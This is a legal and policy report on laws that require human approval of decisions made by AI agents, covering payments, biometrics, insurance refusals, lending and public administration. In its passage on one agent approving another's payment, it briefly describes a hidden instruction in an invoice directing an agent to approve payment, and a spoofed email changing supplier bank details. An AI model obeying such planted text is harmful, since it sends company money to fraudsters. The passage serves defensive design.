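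The rule does require people to evaluate the controls: management must do so every year, with the participation of the chief executive and chief financial officer, who also sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications. Management must also evaluate any change during a quarter that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on the controls. Replacing a team of human approvers with an agent could be such a change.

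Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's annual report to include management's assessment of its controls over financial reporting (GovInfo, *Disclosures in periodic reports*). An outside auditor must attest to that assessment, except at smaller companies and certain recently listed ones that the law calls emerging growth companies.

Auditors test the controls a company has chosen. If the factory's procedure requires the finance director to approve every payment above $50,000, the auditor might pick 25 such payments and check for her approval. If the procedure instead relies on an agent, the auditor needs evidence that the agent works. A company can therefore usually choose whether a human approves each payment, though an auditor who finds the alternative unconvincing can make human approval hard to avoid.

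A company's own procedure can still have legal force. Section 13(b)(5) forbids anyone to "knowingly circumvent" a system of internal accounting controls. If the finance director secretly gives the agent her password so that it can approve payments for her, she may have broken the law even if every payment was correct. The company could instead have openly changed the procedure, provided the remaining controls were good enough.

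A standing authorisation also sets limits. In 2023 the SEC brought a case against Charter Communications, whose board had authorised share buybacks only through trading plans that met a particular SEC rule. According to JD Supra, the SEC found that the company had repeatedly traded under plans that did not qualify, and had no reasonably designed procedures for checking them. The SEC treated this as a violation of the internal accounting controls provision. An agent with authority to pay existing suppliers could cause a similar problem if nothing stopped it from adding new suppliers.

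Critics think the SEC stretches the provision too far. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* argues that neither the statute's wording nor its history supports applying it beyond accounting controls. That dispute matters little for supplier payments, which are ordinary accounting even under the critics' narrower reading.

### COSO's advice on generative AI

The SEC requires management to base its annual evaluation on a recognised framework. Most listed US companies use one from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, released in February 2026, applies that framework to AI, including agents. It is guidance, not law, but auditors may well ask why a company ignored it.

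COSO recommends human checking in proportion to the risk, and treats an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. In one of its examples, an agent that matches transactions posts a match to the accounts automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it.

Paying suppliers is riskier than the bookkeeping in the example. An accountant can reverse a wrong entry the next day, but the factory may never recover $80,000 sent to a fraudster. A confidence threshold adequate for posting entries could therefore be much too lax for approving payments.

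Whoever sets such a threshold in effect approves everything it lets through. If the factory's agent may pay invoices under $10,000 and an employee quietly raises the limit to $100,000, the agent can pay for the conveyor belt, and any other invoice of that size, without anyone's approval. COSO therefore recommends that more than one party approve any change to the threshold and that a sample of the results be checked afterward. It also recommends that the people who can configure an AI system not approve or review its output.

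Adding human approval doesn't necessarily reduce the evidence a company needs. If a manager approves entries using only the AI's output, COSO regards the company as relying on the AI. The company then needs records of the prompt, the configuration and the model version, and a clear rationale for its sampling. It needs less evidence if an employee repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and documents the result.

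### US federal payments

The rules for the US government's own payments do name people. Under the statute in Counsel Stack's *Vouchers*, an official may pay out an executive agency's money only on a voucher certified by the agency's head, or by an officer or employee whom the head has authorised in writing. The statute separates certifying from paying. An AI agent could match the invoice and fill in the voucher for a federal agency's conveyor belt, but it could not certify the voucher because it is neither an officer nor an employee.

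The certifying officer also stands to lose money. *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, published on GovInfo, makes the officer responsible for the facts in the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. If the payment is illegal or incorrect because of a misleading certificate, the officer must repay it. The U.S. Treasury's *Job Aid 1*, a training sheet for these officers, makes clear that the money comes from them personally.

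The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The Comptroller General can also excuse an officer who incurred the obligation in good faith, if no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it.

Suppose an agent prepares a second voucher for the same conveyor belt and the officer certifies it. The government would receive nothing for the second $80,000, so the officer would have to show reasonable diligence. An officer who had checked the payment records and found no record of the first payment would have a good case. An officer who had read only the agent's summary would have a weaker one, because a summary is probably not an official record.

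These officers do not have to study every invoice. Another section of the same title lets agencies audit some vouchers by statistical sampling, and protects officers who act in good faith from liability for errors in vouchers outside the sample. So the law allows a good deal of automated checking, but an accountable person still has to certify.

An agency can't easily move this accountability to a software supplier. GAO decided in *B-236141.2* (1990) that a disbursing officer's strict liability cannot pass to another person unless a law specifically allows it. The agency might still sue the supplier under their contract.

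### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires dual approval for identifications made by remote biometric identification systems. These systems typically identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's user may not act on an identification until "at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

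If a stadium lawfully used such a system to spot banned fans, two trained employees would have to confirm a match before anyone turned the visitor away. A second AI system could not replace either employee, however accurate it was. The rule would not apply to a gate that only checks whether ticket holders are who they claim to be, because the Act excludes systems used solely for such verification.

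The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. But the rule also covers lower-stakes uses. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that recognises public figures in a media archive. Read literally, Article 14(5) would require two people to confirm that a face in old footage belongs to a particular politician before a broadcaster could act on the match.

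Under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the two people can come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the system's operator. Automatic logs may be enough to record their separate verifications. But a second employee who clicks "confirm" because a colleague already has would hardly have verified the match separately.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the most consequential uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's practical value. But the exception depends on the law, so a police force can't exempt itself just because it finds the second check inconvenient.

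The amending regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also delayed the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use or on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### When one agent approves another's payment

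Suppose the packaging factory is a listed US company and uses two agents to pay for its conveyor belt. One prepares the $80,000 payment from the supplier's invoice, and the other checks it and releases the money. Securities law doesn't forbid this, so its legality depends on whether the controls as a whole give reasonable assurance. COSO doesn't discuss this exact arrangement, but its advice on validation and configuration is useful for judging it.

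The second agent is useful only if it catches the first one's mistakes. If the first agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong and the second misses one in 100 of those errors, one wrong payment in 100,000 gets through. But if both agents use the same model and tend to misread the same invoices, the second might miss half the errors, and one wrong payment in 2,000 would get through. At 20,000 payments a year, the factory would make about ten wrong payments annually instead of one every five years.

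Two agents built on the same model could also fall for the same trick, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice to approve the payment. COSO suggests comparing outputs across independent models or with deterministic programs. A model from another supplier should help, though it may have learned from similar data and share some weaknesses. A deterministic program is probably better than any second agent for checking an invoice total against a purchase order.

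Using different models for the two agents doesn't help much if both have the same instructions and information. Suppose a fraudster poses as the conveyor supplier and emails new bank details. If the first agent updates the supplier's record from the email, and the second compares the payment with that record, the details will match and the fraudster will receive $80,000. The second agent should instead start from the purchase order, the delivery record and bank details that someone confirmed by phone when the supplier first signed up. It shouldn't treat the first agent's explanation as evidence.

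A shared administrator is the most serious problem. An employee who can edit both agents' instructions can tell one to prepare a payment to his own account and the other to approve it. Two human colleagues would have to conspire to do this, and either might refuse or report the other. Although the payment log shows two approvals, one person controls both steps, so segregation of duties has failed even if the agents run on different models.

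The factory could fix this by having the purchasing department run the first agent and the finance department run the second, with neither able to change the other's instructions. Any change to the payment limit would need approval from both departments. A person could also repeat the checks each month on a sample of payments weighted toward large ones. If the agents then performed well in tests, management could reasonably argue that the arrangement meets the statutory standard without anyone approving each payment.

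Whether $80,000 is too much to leave to the agents depends on how much the company spends. If it spends $5 billion a year, the payment is routine, and its auditors will care more about errors that repeat across thousands of invoices. At a company that spends $2 million a year, the same payment is 4% of annual spending, and checking the invoice is worth five minutes of the finance director's time.

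## US laws that require a person to make adverse decisions

More than a dozen states now require a human to make or review a health insurer's refusal to pay for care, but they generally let software approve the same care alone. A refusal leaves the patient to pay for the care or go without it, whereas a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier mostly loses its own money. In Illinois, according to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker*, either a health professional or an "accredited automated process" may certify that care is medically necessary, but only a licensed professional may decide that it is not.

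The patient's own doctor has already asked for the scan, so only a refusal overrules a licensed professional. A mistaken approval also costs mainly the insurer, which can decide how much money to risk. Insurers seem to use AI more for approvals than for refusals too. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of companies that sell individual major medical insurance. Of these companies, 68% were using AI, or exploring its use, to approve requests for prior authorisation (an insurer's agreement, before treatment, to pay for it), and 12% to deny them.

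### Older laws that never mention AI

Before AI agents existed, many states already allowed only clinicians to refuse prior authorization requests. Under Arkansas's Prior Authorization Transparency Act of 2017, a "qualified person" working for the insurer may approve a request, but only a physician with an unrestricted Arkansas licence may refuse one. The Act does not mention AI, but an insurer would break it by letting an AI agent refuse requests on its own. Holland & Knight list similar laws in Kentucky, Michigan, New Jersey, Oklahoma and several other states. Searching the statutes only for "artificial intelligence" will miss many of the rules that apply to an insurer's AI agent.

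California's older rule provides that "no individual" other than a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may deny or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. An insurer could have argued that the rule did not apply to software, because software is not an individual. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) ruled out that argument by adding that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" for reasons of medical necessity.

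### The laws of 2024 to 2026

Four states passed laws of this kind in 2025, and seven more did in 2026. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes the Iowa, Utah and Washington laws in detail, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) gives the dates for all seven.

| Law | Who must decide | Which decisions | Effective date |
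|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or competent licensed health professional | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director must individually review the denial | Denials of claims and prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | After 30 June 2026 |
| Maryland HB 820 | A human, because software may not | Denying, delaying or modifying care | 1 October 2025 |
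| Nebraska LB 77 | Physician, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | Denials of prior authorisation | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas SB 815 | A human, because software may not decide even "partly" | Findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
| Alabama SB 63 | Licensed physician or other competent health professional | Denying, delaying or modifying prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | 1 October 2026 |
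| Colorado HB26-1139 | Licensed clinician or other competent regulated professional must review and approve the denial | Denials of coverage on grounds of medical necessity | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Adverse determinations in insurers' reviews of care | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3114 | A person must make or review the decision | Downcoding of claims | 1 January 2028 |
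| Iowa HF 2635 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Denials and downgrades of prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | 1 July 2026 |
| Utah SB 319 | An individual using independent medical judgment | Denials of prior authorisation on clinical grounds | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | Denials of prior authorisation on grounds of medical necessity | 11 June 2026, with some parts from 1 January 2027 |

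The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3114* limits how insurers use software to downcode claims after treatment. An insurer downcodes a claim when it pays for a cheaper service than the one billed, such as a short appointment instead of a long one. Software may flag claims that look overbilled, but it may not bypass the information the doctor submitted. Indiana has had a similar law in force since July 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

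### Why the summaries disagree

Published summaries of these laws often conflict, most of all about Texas. Khan says the Texas law prohibits outright the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* describes a ban on automated refusals "without human oversight", which would let software refuse care if a person supervised it. The enacted text forbids using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". Khan's description is more accurate, because the text has no exception for supervised systems.

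The bill's earlier drafts may explain the confusion. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would only have stopped AI from being the "sole basis" of a refusal. A Senate committee then proposed banning software from "in any way" suggesting, recommending or assisting in a refusal. The final ban is stricter than the first draft but narrower than the second, and it exempts administrative support and fraud detection.

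An early version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned the use of AI to deny care, but the enacted version doesn't mention AI. The National Health Law Program nevertheless describes both Arizona and Maryland as prohibiting AI as the sole basis for a denial. Maryland's ban is broader than a sole-basis rule. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), software "may not deny, delay or modify health care services" at all.

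The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires that a physician or other competent health professional "always" make the decision behind any refusal by an insurer. This is stricter than Becker's account, which reports that AI can't be the only decision-maker. But an insurer can meet the requirement with a signed statement from its representative, if the representative reasonably relied on the company's policies and suppliers, a weakness the summaries miss. The state can fine an insurer up to $5,000, but only for violations repeated often enough to amount to a business practice. In California, by contrast, a health plan that wilfully breaks that state's rule commits a crime.

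### One refused knee scan

Suppose a doctor requests an MRI scan of a patient's painful knee, and the insurer's guideline calls for six weeks of physiotherapy first. If the agent finds six weeks of physiotherapy in the patient's record, none of the laws in the table prevents it from approving the scan immediately. If it finds only four weeks, and one of those laws applies, a person must make any decision to deny the scan.

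If a law said only that AI must not be the "sole basis" for a refusal, the agent could recommend refusing the scan and a clerk could confirm it. The insurer would argue that the clerk's check was a second basis. A North Carolina bill uses this wording, according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Iowa and Nebraska use it too, but they also require a clinician to make the refusal. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), the agent can point out the missing two weeks and recommend refusal, but a physician must normally decide.

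California, Alabama and Washington give a clinician the final decision, but the agent may still prepare the case and draft the refusal letter. In California and Washington, the clinician must also consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. If the notes show that the knee locks and the patient can't do the exercises, a physician who only counts the weeks has not met this requirement.

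California also bars the agent from delaying or modifying care, so it can't approve an X-ray in place of the scan or leave the request in a queue. The insurer normally has five business days to decide, or at most 72 hours in urgent cases. If it refuses, it must give the requesting doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the ban without adding exceptions.

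Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to use "independent medical judgment", so the director can't refuse care only because an AI agent, a human contractor or any other source recommended refusing it. A director who reads only the agent's recommendation and agrees with it breaks the law, even though a qualified doctor has made the final decision. The director must also look at the patient's record. Utah has adopted a similar rule.

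"Clinical peer" describes the human reviewer's qualifications, but states use the term differently. Georgia has required a clinical peer to review denials since 2021, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) describes a clinical peer as a provider licensed in a relevant specialty. An orthopaedic surgeon would presumably qualify to review a denial of the knee scan, but a dermatologist would not. In Nebraska, a clinical peer may replace the physician only when the requester isn't a physician. If a nurse practitioner requested the scan, another nurse practitioner in a similar specialty could probably refuse it.

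The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) may let an AI agent issue a refusal itself once a clinical peer has agreed. The law bars AI from issuing a refusal until a human has carried out a review in which the peer "participates", and from superseding the peer's judgment. The agent therefore could not refuse the scan if the peer thought the patient needed it. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) is clearer, since it requires a qualified professional to review and approve the denial.

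In Texas, it is unclear whether the agent may recommend refusal. A physician who adopts the agent's recommendation has arguably used software to "partly" make the decision, and the Act defines an automated decision system to include software that suggests or recommends. The insurer could answer that legislators considered a ban on recommendations and dropped it. Until a court decides, the safest design is for the agent to approve what it can and send everything else to a physician with the records but no recommendation. Maryland and Washington require insurers to report the use of software in refusals, so they plainly expect it to play some part.

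Most of these laws apply only to refusals on medical grounds. If the patient's insurance ended last month, for example, the agent can usually refuse the scan without a clinician. The statutes also rarely define how thorough a review must be, as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News. Insurers' doctors have been accused of spending only seconds on each claim.

### Medicare Advantage

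Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for people on Medicare, the public programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Under a federal rule in effect since January 2024, these plans may use AI in coverage decisions, but they must judge medical necessity on each person's circumstances. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with expertise "appropriate for the services at issue" must review the decision. The agent could recommend refusing the knee scan, but the plan could not issue the refusal without that review.

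The federal agency that runs Medicare proposed further safeguards for automated systems in November 2024, then left them out of its final rule in April 2025. In a class action filed in 2023, patients allege that UnitedHealth used an AI model to override doctors, knowing that the model had a 90% error rate. A federal court in Minnesota let their contract claims proceed in February 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. If those claims succeed, an insurer that promises its members that a doctor will make decisions could owe them damages for using software instead, even if no regulator acts.

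Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorisation. It is now testing AI for prior authorisation of a limited set of services in six states. The agency that runs Medicare has said that licensed clinicians will make the final decision to refuse a request.

### Employers' own plans

States can't regulate self-insured health plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and typically hires an insurer to handle the paperwork. These plans cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work. SB 1120 might therefore not protect a Californian in a self-insured plan, even if the insurer named on their card has to follow the law for other customers.

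The other neighbour has to rely on federal law. Under the US Labor Department's rules for employee benefit plans, a person who refused a claim can't decide the appeal, and whoever decides an appeal that depends on medical judgment must consult a suitably trained health professional. The rules do not require a clinician for the first decision. An agent could therefore refuse the knee scan on its own, and a patient who did not appeal would never get a human decision.

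### Washington's attempt to stop the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation of AI. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states that have them, with exceptions for matters such as protecting children. The National Health Law Program points out that an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the order would very likely succeed, because the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress.

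All seven of the 2026 insurance laws came after the order, including those of Republican-led Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a second attempt in Congress to pass a ban failed later that year. Insurers have to follow the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

A general federal ban on state AI laws might not override state insurance rules. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. The Arizona and Arkansas laws would be especially hard to override, since they restrict who may refuse care and do not mention AI.

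### Khan's four kinds of human review

Lawmakers have proposed human review in many fields besides insurance. Khan sorts the provisions into four categories by how much they require of the human. The table separates enacted laws from measures that Khan described as bills in August 2026.

| Category | What the human does | Enacted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Takes some part in the decision or reviews it | Virginia HB 1642, on criminal justice; Kentucky SB 4, on public bodies | None named |
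| Worker-in-command | Can reject, modify or override the output | None named | Federal Right to Override Act, on healthcare; California SB 1011, on critical infrastructure |
| Enhancing the weight of worker evaluation | Gathers independent evidence before deciding | None named | California SB 947, on employment; Washington SB 5956, on school discipline |
| Protecting essential functions | Performs a task that software may not | Texas SB 815, on health coverage | Illinois SB 3702, on nursing |

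The weakest category is also the easiest to satisfy on paper. Khan warns that a cursory review can let a business avoid a legal duty, for example where a law excuses it from disclosing its use of AI once a human has looked at the document. Kentucky's law requires human review only for some uses, depending on the risk.

Khan's categories do not distinguish laws that cover only refusals from laws that cover every outcome. An agent in Texas can approve a scan on its own, but under the Illinois nursing bill it could not decide either to admit a patient to hospital or to turn one away.

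### Criminal justice and schools

Virginia's 2025 law covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. It requires a human decision-maker for every decision about detention or release before trial, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. An agent can't release a defendant on its own, even if the prosecutor doesn't object. That makes sense because a mistaken release can endanger other people, whereas mistakenly approving a knee scan mostly wastes money. Khan treats the law as one of the least demanding because it requires only human "involvement". But it also leaves each decision to the judge or official already responsible for it, so having a clerk forward the software's answer would not be enough.

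The Washington school bill sets a stricter evidence requirement. It would bar schools from disciplining students based on an algorithm's prediction or score unless a human had independently investigated and considered the context. If software flagged a student as likely to start a fight, the principal would have to find out what the student had actually done before disciplining the student.

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution normally requires public schools to tell students what they are accused of, and hear their side, before suspending them. The Court had in mind a conversation between the student and the person imposing the discipline. A school that let an AI agent suspend students automatically would struggle to meet that standard, whether or not Washington passes its bill.

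### Hiring and dismissal

No general federal law requires that a human make the decision to reject a job applicant or dismiss a worker. An employer's AI agent can reject applicants without human review, although the employer is liable for any unlawful discrimination that results. A bank's software may also refuse a loan by itself, but the bank must give the applicant specific reasons. Illinois and New York City require employers to tell people about certain automated hiring tools, and New York City also requires an annual bias audit, but neither requires a human to make the decision.

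California's privacy rules on automated decisions come closer to requiring a person to make adverse decisions. Businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare among the decisions they cover. A business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain its logic on request, and generally let them opt out. Violations can cost up to $7,500 each.

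An employer can avoid these duties by involving a human in the decision, because the rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer that wants its agent to dismiss workers without such a person must let them opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the dismissal. For hiring, the employer need not offer either option if it uses the system only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and makes sure that the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

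Starting in May 2027, Alabama will give consumers a right to opt out of profiling for certain solely automated decisions. An opt-out puts a human in the process only for people who ask, so people who never read the notice get much less protection than under a rule like Arkansas's.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and later delayed its start to 30 June 2026. The 2024 version let software make adverse decisions about jobs, loans, housing and insurance, but gave people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The law may have been amended since, so it is worth employers checking the current text before relying on that version.

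California's SB 947, one of the bills that Khan describes, would go further than any of these employment rules. Employers could use an algorithm's recommendation only to assist decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and a human reviewer would have to compile separate evidence about the worker. If an agent recommended dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity, a manager would need evidence beyond the agent's figures, such as the worker's employment record or a supervisor's account of broken equipment.

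## Automated decisions and human oversight in Europe, Britain and Canada

A US bank's software may refuse a loan by itself, but the European Union generally restricts automated decisions about loans, jobs, benefits and insurance. Britain had the same restriction until February 2026, when it switched to a rule that allows most automated decisions and gives people a way to challenge them. Canada's federal government lets its departments automate minor decisions but requires a human to make the most serious ones.

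Suppose a woman applies to borrow €10,000 for a car. The lender's AI agent reads her bank statements, mistakes a change of employer for a lost job, and refuses her within 20 seconds, without anyone at the lender seeing the application.

### The EU's restriction and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the car loan decision qualifies.

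The words "right not to be subject" might suggest that the applicant has to object first. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that reading in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, and treats Article 22 as a prohibition even if nobody invokes it. The lender therefore needs one of three exceptions before its agent refuses anyone:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant.
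2. EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The applicant has explicitly consented.

Most lenders would try the first exception, but European privacy regulators have said that automation isn't "necessary" if the lender could achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way. A lender with 50,000 applications a week has a better argument than one with 50, which could have an employee read them. Consent is also hard to rely on because the applicant must be free to refuse, so the lender would probably have to offer a human decision to anyone who does.

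A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant give her side, contest the refusal and obtain human intervention. She could send her new employment contract, and an employee with the power to change the result would have to look at it. Under the second exception, the law that authorises the decision sets the safeguards. A company that breaks Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

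A newer EU directive on consumer credit adds to these rights. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves any automated processing, even if a human also takes part, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of when such decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove the car lender's main difficulty but keep the applicant's right to human intervention. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU passed the package's AI provisions separately in the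 summer of 2026. They were still negotiating the GDPR amendments when the AI provisions took effect in late July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A British lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary or obtain the applicant's consent. Its agent can refuse the car loan on its own, provided that the lender tells the applicant about the decision and lets her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Applicants in the EU have much the same rights after a refusal, but a British lender can automate the refusal far more easily.

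These articles apply only where a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, distinguishes this involvement, which happens while the lender is making the decision, from human intervention, which is a review after an automated decision for people who ask for one. The articles therefore don't apply if an employee considers the car loan before the lender refuses it. If the refusal is automated, the safeguards they require include having an employee reconsider it at the applicant's request.

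Software that applies a fixed rule may not be making a decision. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A human chose the cards, and the system applies that choice. By the same reasoning, the articles on automated decisions probably don't cover a lender's program that rejects everyone under 18, but they do cover an agent that reads bank statements and assesses whether someone can repay.

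The British safeguards also cover favourable decisions. The ICO treats a bank's automatic choice whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit as solely automated. A borrower might use the safeguards if an agent approved a loan she could not repay. The American insurance laws, by contrast, mostly restrict refusals.

The British rules are much stricter for sensitive data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A lender may not base a significant decision even partly on such data without meaningful human involvement, with two exceptions. The first applies if the applicant gives explicit consent. The second applies if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An ordinary car loan is unlikely to qualify for the second exception.

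That limit could apply to AI agents more often than to older credit-scoring programs. A program that takes in only income, debts and missed payments receives no sensitive data, but the bank statements an agent reads, perhaps six months of them, may show payments to a fertility clinic, a mosque or a union. If the agent refuses the loan, the lender may struggle to prove that those payments played no part. The lender would be safer deleting those entries before the agent reads the statements, obtaining explicit consent, or having a person make the decision.

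A lender also can't automate significant decisions if its legal basis for using personal data is a "recognised legitimate interest". This new basis covers certain public-interest purposes that the law has approved in advance, and few lenders would need it for a car loan.

Ministers can change the rule without a new Act by making regulations that Parliament approves. These can specify whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful, or add to the safeguards. A lender that designs its process around today's wording may therefore have to change that process at fairly short notice.

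The Act's parallel rules for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the usual safeguards where, for instance, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect therefore gets a human review without having to ask for one, which makes sense because someone who doesn't know about a decision can't contest it.

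### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not to the tax agency or any private lender. To compare it with the other two rules, suppose the woman applies to a loan scheme run by a federal department.

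Before using the agent, the department must complete a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for decisions that have little effect and are easy to reverse, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious, often permanent effects. The agent may decide alone at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV, people must take part at specified points and "the final decision must be made by a human".

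That wording comes from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement and also called for people to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the two higher levels. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarizes the amendments and mentions greater transparency, accountability and testing, but no loosening of the rule on final decisions.

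The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A score above 50% puts a system in Level III or IV, where a human has to make the decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, data quality and appeals. If a department scores at least 80% on these, it can take 15% off its risk score.

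If the loan agent scores 90 risk points, or 53%, it falls in Level III, and an official must make every final decision. If the department also scores 62 points for safeguards, the agent's risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II and allows it to refuse loans by itself. That is reasonable if the safeguards prevent wrong refusals, but the department can earn the points for having a process without showing that it works. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so not knowing about a risk can lower the score.

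Canada's directive is stricter than the European and British rules in one respect, because it still applies when a person makes the final decision. Article 22 and its British replacement do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so a lender can avoid them by giving a person a meaningful role. The Canadian directive applies even when the software only summarises a file for the official who decides. The department must still assess the system, test it for bias, and tell people how to challenge the result.

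But the directive is an internal government instruction, not a statute. The government can discipline officials or departments that ignore it, and a department can ask a central review board for an exception. An applicant who wants a court to overturn the refusal would normally rely on general administrative law.

### The car loan under each rule

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Canada: federal directive |
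|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Most organisations that use personal data | Most organisations that use personal data | About 97 federal institutions |
| Can the agent refuse the loan alone? | Only under one of three exceptions | Usually, but rarely if it uses sensitive data | Only at Levels I and II |
| What the human does | Reviews the refusal if the applicant asks | Reviews the refusal if the applicant asks | Makes the final decision at Levels III and IV |
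| If the applicant never complains | No human need look, if an exception applies | No human need look | A human still decides at Levels III and IV |

The applicant in the example may not know that the agent wrongly treated her as unemployed, so a refusal without an explanation would give her little reason to complain. If the agent wrongly refuses 300 people a year and one in ten asks for a review, 270 never get a human decision. At Level III in Canada, an official would decide all 300 cases, but an official who read only the agent's summary could easily repeat its mistake.

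### The EU AI Act requires overseers

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to human control. For systems that it classes as high-risk, it requires people who can supervise the system as a whole. Annex III of the Act lists eight fields that contain high-risk uses:

- biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of electricity
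- education, including admissions and the marking of exams
- employment, including hiring, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within these fields, only the uses that the annex specifies count as high-risk. The car-loan agent is high-risk because it assesses whether a person is creditworthy. Software that only looks for financial fraud falls outside the credit category, as does an agent that tells customers when the lender's branches open.

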